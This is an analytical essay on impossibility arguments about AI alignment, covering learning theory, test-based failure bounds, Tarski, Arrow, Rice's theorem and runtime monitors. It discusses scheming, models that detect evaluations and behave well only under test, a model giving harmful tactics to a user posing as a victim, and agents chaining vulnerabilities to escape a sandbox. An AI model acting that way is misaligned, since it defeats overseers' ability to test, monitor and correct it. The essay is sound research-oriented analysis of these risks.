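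Saul Kripke's 1982 puzzle is about following a rule. Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57. All their sums so far fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asked what fact about this person makes it true that they meant addition all along, and argued that such a fact is very hard to find.

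Kripke's puzzle seems less threatening for AI. An engineer needs to know what a network will output for 68 + 57, and can run it to find out without settling what the network means by "+". Goodman's puzzle does apply to AI, and philosophers still disagree about the solution. In practice people rely on background knowledge. For example, nobody knows of any mechanism that would make an emerald's colour depend on when someone first looks at it. A language model, however, can read the date in its prompt, and might detect that it has gained access to a power grid. These facts about models, rather than the infinity of alternatives, are a good reason to worry more about models than about emeralds.

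### Whether the argument proves too much

If a bridge has stood for fifty years, that fits the theory that it will keep standing, but it also fits infinitely many theories on which it collapses at some future date. A medicine's successful trials are likewise consistent with it turning poisonous in 2030. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about gravity. If step 4 were valid, we should expect gravity to fail.

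The questioner replies that simple explanations tend to be right about nature, whereas learning algorithms can have complex unintended consequences. This is plausible, but it abandons the general argument. It implies that alternatives of the same logical form deserve different probabilities in different cases, so we have to examine each case.

Arvan mostly accepts the consequence for people. He thinks that AI can be "adequately aligned" only as humans are, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But his argument applies to this remedy too, because any evidence that an AI responds to incentives equally fits an AI that will respond to them only until it is strong enough to ignore the police. Deterrence would also be least useful in the case he worries about most, where the AI has gained power over humanity.

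One reply on LessWrong objects that engineers have tools besides testing. In 1994 Intel spent $475 million recalling a processor that made mistakes in division. There are more than 10^38 pairs of 64-bit strings, too many to test, so Intel turned to formal verification, which covers all pairs at once. The reply adds that doing the same for a superhuman AI would be much harder. One reason is that everybody agrees on what correct division is, but not on what correct behaviour is for such an AI.

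Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues start from a fact similar to Arvan's in *You Are What You Eat* (2025). Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. They agree with him that standard testing isn't enough to show that widely used, generally intelligent systems are safe. But they treat this as a reason to study how patterns in the data shape what a network learns, which seems a better response than concluding that nobody can ever know whether such systems are safe.

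### Counting programs instead of functions

A similar dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Some people have argued that many more goals would lead to scheming than to honest behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that there are also many more ways for a neural network to memorise its training data than to generalise. By the same reasoning, networks should only memorise, but they often generalise well.

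A commenter on the post, who takes scheming seriously, explains the failure differently. Suppose a thousand data points lie on a straight line. Many programs compute that line, because one can add comments or unused code to the shortest one. It is therefore a mistake to count only one way to learn the line, but countless ways to memorise the points and do anything elsewhere.

Suppose, for illustration, that the line takes 100 bits of code and memorising the points takes 10,000. Among programs of 20,000 bits, about 2^19,900 start with the code for the line and continue with text that the computer ignores. Only about 2^10,000 start with the memorised points, including every choice of what to do elsewhere. So a program picked at random from the two groups almost certainly computes the line.

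This doesn't show that training produces honest models. "Tell the truth until you have power" may need only slightly more code than "tell the truth", and neural networks aren't random programs. Another commenter points out that researchers still don't understand well which functions training favours. Whether models will scheme is therefore worth debating, but counting the possible functions can't settle it.

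### Learning from finitely many examples

Infinity alone doesn't prevent learning either. Suppose a machine overheats above some exact temperature, and nobody knows which. Each real number in the range gives a different possible rule, so there are uncountably many rules. A learner is given *n* randomly chosen temperatures, each labelled "safe" or "overheats", and sets the threshold at the lowest temperature labelled "overheats".

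The learner can then be wrong only about temperatures between the true threshold and its own. For it to be wrong more than 1% of the time, all *n* examples must fall outside the range just above the true threshold that contains 1% of cases. The probability of that is 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So about 300 examples give 95% confidence that the learner will be right at least 99% of the time, although uncountably many rules still fit the examples.

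This works because threshold rules are inflexible. None can label the lower of two temperatures "overheats" and the higher one "safe". The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of yes-or-no rules is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds, it is 1. Some fixed number of random examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The class of all functions on an infinite set of inputs has an infinite VC dimension, and Arvan's argument puts no restriction on the functions. For a large neural network, the dimension can be finite but so large that the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Networks generalise much better than the theorem guarantees, and nobody fully knows why.

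*The Alignment Trap* argues that there is an "Enumeration Paradox": people use machine learning because they can't list all the necessary safety rules, but making it safe requires examples that only such a list could generate. The overheating machine is a counterexample, because someone who can see whether it has overheated can label the examples without knowing the rule, just as people who can't define a cat can label photos of cats. A better version of the worry is that nobody will provide examples of dangers nobody has thought of.

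It also matters whether the examples are random. If an opponent chooses each temperature halfway between the highest known to be safe and the lowest known to overheat, and doesn't have to fix the true threshold in advance, the opponent can make every prediction wrong forever. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner. It is infinite for thresholds on the real line, but only about 32 if the thermometer stores temperatures in 32 bits.

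Spelda and Stritecky (2025) use this measure in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* to argue that alignment can be unpredictable even with finitely many possible responses. They treat a model's safe responses as a class to learn, and cite a proof that no fast method can even approximate the Littlestone dimension of every such class. They also see an advantage, since attackers would have the same difficulty predicting how to break the model. But the proof assumed a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the October 2026 refutation showed to be false. The result may still be true, but that proof no longer supports it. We can also measure how often a model makes mistakes without knowing the worst-case number.

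People also often use no-free-lunch theorems to argue that learning is hopeless. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning methods do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible function with equal weight. Suppose a learner has seen the right yes-or-no answers for six of eight possible inputs. There are four ways to fill in the other two. If all four are equally likely, every method gets one of the two right on average.

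The assumption rules out learning from the start, because it makes what we have seen irrelevant to what we haven't. If it were true, experience would be useless to bridge builders and doctors too. A different version of the theorem, which doesn't use averages, shows that every learner does badly on some task. This has the same order of "every" and "some" as Turing's theorem, and it doesn't imply that a given learner fails on the task someone cares about.

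### What three million clean tests establish

Testing can put an upper bound on how often a model fails, even though it can't identify the exact function the model has learned. Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of uses. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*pn*). When *pn* is 3, this is about 5%. So if the model passes all *n* tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

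Three million tests without a failure therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in a million uses, which still allows about a thousand failures in a billion uses. The true rate might be much lower, or zero, but the tests alone can't establish that. A thousand failures would hardly matter if each gave someone the wrong opening hours for a shop, but they would be a disaster if each gave someone a usable recipe for nerve gas.

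The number of possible prompts doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is the same even if there are infinitely many. This answers step 4. Finite evidence can support a conclusion about an infinite set of situations, as long as the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system.

That condition often fails. Suppose one kind of prompt always causes a failure, and it makes up one in ten million test prompts. Three million tests would have a 74% chance of missing it completely. If that kind of prompt then becomes popular and makes up one in a thousand of the prompts people send, a billion uses will produce a million failures rather than a thousand.

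### Models that recognise tests

The limit also fails if a model can detect tests. A model that detects every test and behaves well during each one will pass any number of them, however it behaves the rest of the time.

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this argument. He assumes that a model's behaviour can depend on some signal correlated with being tested, and that evaluators see only its behaviour in finitely many tests. Under these assumptions, evaluators can't tell from good results whether a model is aligned or merely behaves well under test conditions. To show that this can happen, he trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Because he trained it to do this, the experiment doesn't measure how often it happens by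 accident.

Other models have done something similar. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, who found that models sometimes detected that they were being tested and acted innocently to pass tests they would otherwise have failed.

This is much stronger evidence than the existence of infinitely many functions, because it concerns one particular misaligned function and gives a reason to think that models might learn it. Developers can also work on it. Suppose a model fails on one in a thousand uses when it doesn't notice a test, and it notices 99% of tests. Three million tests then include 30,000 that it doesn't notice, and about 30 of these will reveal a failure. If it misses only one test in a million, about three tests will go unnoticed, and they will probably reveal no failures.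 The *n* in 3/*n* is effectively the number of tests that the model doesn't recognise, which the developer may not know.

Checking a random sample of real uses would help, because real uses are not staged. It wouldn't help with Arvan's example, because a model that waits until it has power also behaves well in real use until it is too late. Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators also need information from inside the model, but stresses that behavioural tests remain useful for finding failures and for measuring compliance under the conditions they cover.

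### Hallucination theorems and hallucination rates

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli used a diagonal argument to prove that hallucination can't be eliminated. They started with a list of language models that a program can generate and a list of all prompts. They defined the "true" answer to the *n*th prompt as one that differs from the answers of the first *n* models, so every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many prompts.

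The proof is correct, but the "truth" in it is a function built to contradict the models, unrelated to real facts such as the capital of France. Under the proof's definition, any answer that differs from this function is a hallucination, so a model that always answers "I don't know" also counts as hallucinating.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a more informative explanation in the same year. It concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and models that are calibrated, meaning roughly that their probabilities match how often things occur in the training data. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the data is a good estimate of how often the next fact would be missing from it. When a calibrated model generates such facts, it will therefore make some up at about that rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at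 least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues pointed out in 2025 that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, such as one that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. A model that can abstain doesn't have to guess, although Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quotes Vempala as calling hallucinations "inevitable", on the grounds that a model with limited data will sometimes have to guess.

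The article also describes a newer Nature study by Vempala and his colleagues that explains why models guess anyway. Most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. If a right answer instead earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and abstaining scores zero, a guess raises the expected score only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The study recommends that tests state their scoring rules openly.

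Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's theorem doesn't show how often a particular model hallucinates in use, because it applies equally to a model that is never wrong about capital cities and one that is always wrong about them.

Someone choosing a model has to measure both how many questions it answers correctly and how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, so 12% of its responses are wrong. Another answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on 5% of the rest. Only 3% of its responses are wrong, but it leaves 57% of the questions unanswered.

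## Test the arguments that human values cannot be specified

The filter that Melo and colleagues proposed is only as good as its judge, the function that approves or rejects outputs. Some people argue that nobody can write a good enough judge, either because no exact definition captures "harm" or "good" or because people's principles contradict each other.

### Tarski's theorem and the liar sentence

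The logician Alfred Tarski proposed a simple test for a definition of truth. The definition has to imply that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence of the language. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, explains why a consistent language can't pass this test for its own sentences. The difficulty comes from the liar sentence:

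*This sentence is not true.*

By Tarski's test, the liar sentence is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction.

Encoding sentences as numbers lets a sentence of arithmetic refer to itself, even though arithmetic has no word for "this sentence". Suppose some formula True(*x*) held for exactly the numbers that encode true sentences of arithmetic. Gödel's technique would then yield a sentence *L* that holds if and only if True does not hold for *L*'s own number. *L* would be true if and only if it was not true, so no such formula exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* contrasts *L* with Gödel's own sentence, which is unprovable but not paradoxical.

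Undefinability is relative to a language, much as unprovability is relative to a theory. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) includes this restriction when it states that the language of arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. A richer language, such as that of set theory, can define truth for arithmetic by starting with simple formulas such as "*x* is greater than *y*" and working up to compound ones. Set theory can't define truth for its own sentences, but a still richer language can define it for them.

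### From "true" to "harmful"

Tarski's proof that a language can't define truth doesn't show that it can't define harm, even if harm is more complicated. The proof depends on being able to go from "'snow is white' is true" to "snow is white" and back. No such rule applies to harm, since "snow is white" can be true without being harmful. "This sentence is harmful" is therefore not a paradox, and is probably just false.

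Tarski extended his result to a few other notions that relate expressions to things, such as what a name refers to. He didn't extend it to ordinary predicates such as "white", and "harmful" seems to be one of those. Arithmetic can even define some complicated properties of its own sentences, including whether a given theory proves them.

The theorem does affect some specifications. For example, you can't write the rule "never assert a false sentence of arithmetic" in the language of arithmetic, but you can write it in set theory.

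*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) claims, as a "Tarski-style" result, that no sound theory has a formula that the theory proves for exactly the agents that are AGIs. The proof starts from a theorem that no algorithm can decide which agents are AGIs, not from a liar sentence. It argues that such a formula would give us that algorithm, because a program could search for a proof of the formula and a proof of its negation at the same time. But the formula only has to be provable when the agent is an AGI. When the agent isn't one, the negation might not be provable either, so both searches might go on forever.

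Halting is a counterexample to this step. The statement "program *a* halts on input *i*" is provable in ordinary arithmetic exactly when it is true, yet halting is undecidable. Halting also has an exact definition, so a property can be undecidable and still definable. Similarly, a definition of harm could be exact even if no program could apply it to every case.

### Probabilities instead of truth

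Tarski's theorem shows that a language can't contain its own truth predicate. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that it can still contain a function that gives the probability of each of its sentences.

Let *G* be the sentence "the probability of *G* is below 30%". If a system gives *G* a probability above 30%, such as 40%, and is certain that the figure is above 30%, it should be certain that *G* is false and give it 0%. If it gives *G* a probability below 30%, such as 20%, and is certain of that, it should be certain that *G* is true and give it 100%. That leaves only 30%, but if the system is certain that the figure is exactly 30%, it should again conclude that *G* is false.

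The *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the solution, which is to let the system know its own probabilities only approximately. It can be certain that the probability of *G* is between 29.99% and 30.01%, or within any narrower range around 30%, but not that it is exactly 30%. The four researchers proved that such consistent probabilities exist, but the proof doesn't show how to compute them.

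The system also can't assign probability 1 to the claim that its probabilities follow this rule in general. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that it can't assign even a positive probability to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and follow a version of the rule.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* describes a stranger problem. Let *G* now be "the probability of *G* is below 1". The system has to give this sentence probability 1, so it is certain that some number is below 1 but above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. No ordinary number meets all these conditions, so the system gives probability zero to the claim that it is reasoning about the ordinary whole numbers. A weaker rule for adding probabilities avoids this result.

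Using probabilities does not avoid every version of Tarski's theorem either. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that arithmetic can't define any probability function that interprets arithmetical sentences as statements about the ordinary whole numbers. Such a function would give probability 1 to the true sentences of arithmetic and 0 to the false ones, so defining it would amount to defining arithmetical truth.

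### The gap between harm and its specification

Another argument uses information theory. Let *O* be whether an action is really harmful and *S* what the specification implies about it. The entropy H(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about *O* before we consult the specification. The mutual information I(*O*; *S*) is the amount of that uncertainty that the specification removes. The gap between harm and its specification is then

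H(*O*) − I(*O*; *S*).

The argument assumes that harm is external, meaning that something other than the specification determines what is harmful, and concludes that the gap can never be zero. A further claim is that language is ambiguous, because people continually negotiate what phrases such as "hate speech" mean.

A system can exactly represent a rule that comes from outside it. The law sets the speed limit on a road, and a car's software can contain the same number. The ambiguity of language is a better reason to expect a gap between a rule and the system's version of it, but ambiguity matters much more for a rule about hate speech than for a limit of 10 milligrams.

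The gap is also a poor measure of safety. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, so H(*O*) is 1 bit, and compare four filters:

| What the filter blocks | Gap | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests and no harmless ones | 0 bits | None |
| All harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones | 0.24 bits | None |
| 90% of harmful requests and no harmless ones | 0.24 bits | 10% |
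| All harmless requests and no harmful ones | 0 bits | All |

The last filter does the opposite of what people want, but it has no gap, because you can always tell from its verdict whether a request is harmful. The second filter has a gap but lets nothing harmful through. So a partial specification can be safe if it blocks borderline requests, though this makes it somewhat less useful. But the people writing it have to recognise which requests are borderline, and they may not have thought of some kinds of harm at all.

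### The drone that never decides

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues from the halting problem that machines that learn moral principles from data can't be moral agents. He imagines an AI flying a military drone toward enemy aircraft. The AI is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. Just before the strike, it detects civilians near the target and has to reconsider. If it never finishes reconsidering, it carries out its last decision and strikes.

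To rule out the possibility that the AI fails to reach a decision, people would need a "Moral Checking Machine" that determines in advance whether it will reach one. Passamonti argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible. He concludes that the AI isn't a moral agent, because a moral agent has to be able to decide in all circumstances and in the time available.

But the halting problem only rules out a checker that works for every possible AI, and the time limit makes the question decidable. Also, the civilians are in danger only because the drone strikes by default. If it aborted unless the AI confirmed the strike within two seconds, an endless calculation would not harm them. Aborting could sometimes be wrong, but that is a moral problem unrelated to halting.

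If the lack of a perfect checker disqualifies machines, it also disqualifies people. Passamonti writes that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", even if only to continue with the current one, but he gives no reason for this. People sometimes freeze, or are still thinking when time runs out. A person can also carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper. An operator could resolve to call off a strike only if some calculation ends. If operators had unlimited time and paper, a checker that could predict the outcome of every such resolution would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

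Passamonti restricts his conclusion to machines that learn from data because nobody can read what they have learned. That is a good reason to worry about what the drone will decide, but it gives no reason to think that the drone will never decide. The halting problem also applies to programs with handwritten rules.

### Combining people's interests

Paradoxes of aggregation are a more serious problem for specifying human values, because they show that principles many people accept contradict each other.

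A simple case comes up when developers train a reward model, a network that scores an AI's outputs, on comparisons by several people. Suppose three people rank three replies from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so no set of scores can match all three majorities.

Arrow's theorem of 1950 generalises this problem. With at least three options and two people, no rule for combining rankings meets five reasonable conditions at once, including that no single person dictates the result. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sensibly recommends identifying and reporting which condition a training scheme gives up.

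Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because it assumes that nobody can compare how strongly different people prefer things. He is more concerned about paradoxes that remain even if we know exactly how well off everyone is. The simplest one he discusses comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The numbers here are only for illustration, and a welfare of 1 means a life barely worth living:

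| World | Population | Why it seems at least as good as the world before it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | (Compared with D) Very good lives matter more than many lives barely worth living |
| B | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | Everyone in A is better off, and the extra lives are worth living |
| C | 100 million at 2 | The total is the same, and everyone has an equal share |
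| D | 100 million at 3 | Everyone is better off, so D is strictly better |

Each step seems reasonable, but together they imply that A is better than itself. An objective function gives each world a single score, and no score can be higher than itself, so any such function must violate at least one of the four principles. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't avoid this, because the learned function still gives each world a single score.

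This doesn't show that nobody can write an exact objective. Some philosophers accept that D is better than A, which makes their ranking consistent. Eckersley replies that people disagree so much about which principle to give up that building one answer into a powerful system would be irresponsible. He also argues that the problem isn't limited to future superintelligence, since a system that allocates doctors' time already has to trade off the length and quality of different people's lives.

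Eckersley proposes uncertain objectives instead. One version is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of worlds unranked. He proves that at least two of the comparisons have to be uncertain. If only the comparison between A and D is left out, the other three steps still imply that D is better than A.

The other version gives each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1, and at least one probability must be 25% or more. For a circle of *n* steps, at least one must be 1/*n* or more.

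The drawback is that the AI may not know what to do. It can ask people, look for a better option, choose at random or do nothing, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Some rules would bring back the circle. If the AI is 75% confident in each of the four steps and always moves to the world that is more likely to be better, it will go from A to B to C to D and back to A. The AI can avoid this by considering all four worlds at once. If each has a 25% chance of being best, a rule that requires a clear lead would make the AI ask for help.

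Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents will nearly always try to disempower others if they are certain of an open-ended objective, but usually won't if they are uncertain. He doesn't prove this, and it may be too optimistic about uncertain agents, because money and power are useful for almost any objective.

### Infinite value

Adding up welfare causes another problem if the future is endless. Compare two streams, with one number for each day:

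- **Stream 1:** 1, 1, 1, 1, …
- **Stream 2:** 2, 2, 2, 2, …

Both totals are infinite, so an AI that maximises the total has no reason to prefer stream 2, even though stream 2 is better every day. It also has no reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy a million units of welfare tomorrow, because the total would still be infinite. This matters even if an endless future is very unlikely. An action with a one in a billion chance of leading to stream 1, and no chance of an infinite loss, has an infinite expected total.

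A partial ranking solves the easy cases. We can call one stream better than another if it is never worse and sometimes better, which puts stream 2 ahead. We can also compare running totals, but some pairs stay unranked. A stream that repeats 2, 0, 0, 2 forever is one unit ahead of stream 1 after the first day, level after the second, one behind after the third and level after the fourth, and then the cycle repeats. Leaving these two unranked seems reasonable, because neither is clearly better.

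A bounded horizon of 100 years, or 36,500 days, gives the two streams finite totals of 36,500 and 73,000. But the AI would then accept a catastrophe on day 36,501 in exchange for one extra unit of welfare before it. Counting each day 0.01% less than the day before avoids the sudden cutoff and gives totals of 10,000 and 20,000. However, welfare a century from now would count only about 2.6% as much as welfare today.

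A machine can obey a constraint, such as a limit of 10 milligrams per dose, without adding up people's welfare. But a constraint doesn't determine which permitted action is best, and a constraint against any risk of harm would forbid almost everything.

An AI that is uncertain about its objective could learn from people's choices that they prefer stream 2. But if the AI averages over possible objectives and gives "maximise the total" a probability of 0.1%, that objective's infinite value will outweigh all the others. To prevent this, the AI also needs a limit on how large any value can be, or a way to compare streams without using totals.

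### Advice that helps both sides

Even when everyone agrees on what is good, an AI may not be able to achieve all of it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind that depends on strategy, not on self-reference. It begins with the familiar problem that an attacker can pretend to be a defender. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but it described such tactics to a user who claimed to be the likely victim.

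In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI wants to help the defender but can't tell the two apart, so both receive its advice. Finding the best strategy from scratch is hard for the players. But in almost all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a system of linear equations, which is much easier. So if the attacker has at least as much computing power as the defender and can solve such equations, these three conditions can't all hold:

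- The advice always lets the defender find her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to find his.
- The advice is public.

If the attacker could find his best strategy without help, the theorem would be trivially true. Researchers believe the two tasks differ in difficulty, but nobody has proved it.

The second condition is also narrower than the word "harm" suggests. In these games, the defender's best strategy guarantees her a certain result whatever the attacker knows, so the advice mainly endangers defenders who don't receive or follow it.

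Mattsson and colleagues also study advice about facts. In one game, a treasure is in one of two places, and players who search the same place split it. Without advice, each player gets half on average. If only the defender knows where the treasure is, she gets three quarters on average. If both know, they go there and get half each, so public advice doesn't help her.

Sometimes the AI can help by revealing only part of what it knows. Another game has four equally likely situations. If both players know the situation, the defender is sure to win in two of them and the attacker in the other two. Revealing everything gives the defender a 50% chance, the same as revealing nothing. If the AI reveals only the two situations that favour her, she wins both of those and half of the others, which raises her chance to 75%.

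An AI that tries to help can also make things worse when the game is not purely competitive. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know whether a defender is strong or weak makes only a minor attack. An AI that wants to protect the defender will reveal when she is strong, because this deters the attack. The attacker can then infer from the AI's silence that she is weak, and make a major attack. In Mattsson and colleagues' example, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. She would be better off if the AI could commit to never revealing anything.

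In practice, developers have to choose which condition to give up. The AI could give less precise advice, but competition between developers discourages this. It could ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily, although an attacker might invent a convincing story. Developers can also check who their users are, and some already do this by giving their most advanced models only to approved organisations at first.

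## Work out which guarantees remain possible

Because of Rice's theorem, anyone who wants a guarantee about what a program computes has to give up at least one of four demands on the verifier: that it accepts every program, always finishes, never certifies an unsafe program and certifies every safe one. Each choice has its own cost:

| Demand given up | What becomes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
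| Accepting every program | An exact check for a restricted class, such as programs with a small fixed memory | Developers have to keep the system inside the class |
| Certifying every safe program | A check that certifies a program only if it finds a proof in the time allowed | Some safe programs never run |
| Never certifying an unsafe program | Tests and scanners | Some unsafe programs run |
| Always finishing | A search that eventually finds every violation | The search never certifies anything |

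Giving up the last demand helps least. To check the property "never returns DELETE", a search can run the program on input 1 for one step, then on inputs 1 and 2 for two steps each, and so on. If some input makes the program return DELETE, the search will eventually find it. Otherwise, the search runs forever. No method can eventually confirm every safe program, because running it alongside the search would decide whether any given program is safe, which is impossible.

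Logicians call statements such as "no input ever makes this program return DELETE" Π₁. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies this to computer security. However long defenders go without seeing an attack, that doesn't prove the system is safe. They would need a proof about that particular system.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal requires the verifier to finish in polynomial time, rather than just to always finish, and argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and this fast. One argument combines the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks with Rice's theorem, and it works if P ≠ NP. The other is supposed to work even if P = NP. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one might give the same outputs on all of them. To avoid certifying the misaligned one, the verifier then has to reject the aligned one too.

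This overlooks that a verifier can read the system as well as run it. Agarwal illustrates the argument with a system that has a single parameter θ. It outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for the rest, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Someone who can only run the system can't tell θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 without trying an input between the two. But anyone who can open the file can read θ and compare it with 0.05, and that check is sound, complete and very fast. So the argument applies to a customer or regulator who can only send inputs and look at the outputs, but not to the developer.

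Agarwal also trained a network with 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square of inputs. A simpler method related to α,β-CROWN could certify boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theorem, but a laptop could check the whole square exactly in a moment. Each unit switches on or off along one straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 regions. The output is linear within each region, so checking the regions' corners is enough to find its lowest value.

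Agarwal's advice is better than the second theorem. Anyone who makes a safety claim should specify which demand they have given up, which inputs and what error rate the claim covers, and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. The company measured this on its own prompts, so the figure doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to others.

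### Cohen's virus theorem

Computer security has had a theorem of this kind since 1984, when Fred Cohen published one of the first studies of computer viruses. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. To prove that no detector is always right, he adapted the halting argument. He described a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the detector returns "not a virus".

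He also tested a virus on a Unix system, with the administrators' permission. In each of five attacks, it gained full control of the machine in under an hour, and the average time was under half an hour.

David Chess and Steve White of IBM strengthened the theorem in 2000 by describing a single virus that no detector can detect perfectly. For any single program, some detector gives the right answer, but this virus rewrites itself as it spreads, so it is an infinite family of programs. Each copy contains a routine that the virus replaces at random. For any detector, some possible copy has that detector as its routine and spreads only if the detector fails to flag it.

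People built virus scanners despite both theorems. Scanners look for fragments of known viruses, watch for behaviour typical of viruses and run suspicious files in isolation. They sometimes flag harmless files and sometimes miss malicious ones. After an update in April 2010, McAfee's scanner flagged an essential Windows file as a virus and disabled computers around the world. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, although Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier. Still, scanners catch most copies of viruses that somebody has already analysed, and most people can use a computer without thinking much about viruses. This is partly because of measures that don't require detection, such as backups, or phones that prevent apps from accessing each other's data.

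So the theorem was a poor guide to how well defenders would do. That is somewhat encouraging for AI, but AI differs from viruses in two important ways. Scanner companies usually learn about a new virus from its first victims, which is tolerable because people can wipe a computer and start again. If the first failure of an advanced AI were large enough, nobody could start again. A virus also depends on its author to study the scanner between versions, while a capable AI might look for gaps in its monitoring by itself.

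In another respect, AI developers have the easier job. A scanner has only seconds to classify a stranger's program, on a machine whose owner wants to run it. Developers choose how to build their system, can examine it for months and can decide not to run it.

### Stopping a program at run time

A verifier has to predict what a program will do, whereas a monitor only has to watch the program and stop it just before a forbidden step. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce.

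One of his examples is the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a certain file. The monitor needs only two states, "not read yet" and "read". It switches to the second when the program reads the file, and from then on it blocks every attempt to send. Whether a program will ever try to break this rule is undecidable in general, but the monitor can enforce the rule without predicting that, because it blocks each attempt as it happens. The output filter that Melo and colleagues proposed works the same way.

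This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the monitor changes what programs do instead of sorting them into safe and unsafe ones. Every program therefore obeys the rule while the monitor is running.

A monitor can enforce only safety properties in the technical sense, which require that something bad never happens and whose violations can always be detected from a finite part of the run. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, uses traffic lights to contrast "always" with "eventually". A monitor can enforce "there is never more than one green light" by blocking a second one. It can't enforce "light 4 eventually turns yellow", because the light could always turn yellow later. Adding a deadline of 60 seconds lets the monitor detect a failure, but stopping the program won't turn the light yellow.

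| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| No dose above 10 milligrams | Yes, by blocking the order |
| Never more than one green light | Yes, by blocking the second |
| Light 4 eventually turns yellow | No, since it might always happen later |
| The output reveals nothing about the password | Not exactly, since that depends on what the program would have output with a different password |
| No action harms anyone | Only if the monitor can recognise a harmful action before it happens |

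When a monitor can't enforce a rule, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one instead. In the password example, it could block all output once the program has read the password, though that might make the program useless. The last row is the difficult one for AI because a monitor can detect that an agent is about to send an email but may not be able to predict that the email will persuade someone to make a terrible decision.

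The program must also be unable to get around the monitor. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* discusses a July incident in which agents running in a sandbox, an isolated environment, chained together several vulnerabilities. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but no test had covered those vulnerabilities.

### Nayebi's finite horizon

One can check a limited number of steps ahead, which is a middle ground between predicting everything and watching one step at a time. Nayebi does this for corrigibility in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). Corrigibility requires an agent to shut down when people ask, leave its off switch alone and build only successors that do the same. He first proves, by the standard reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever break these rules.

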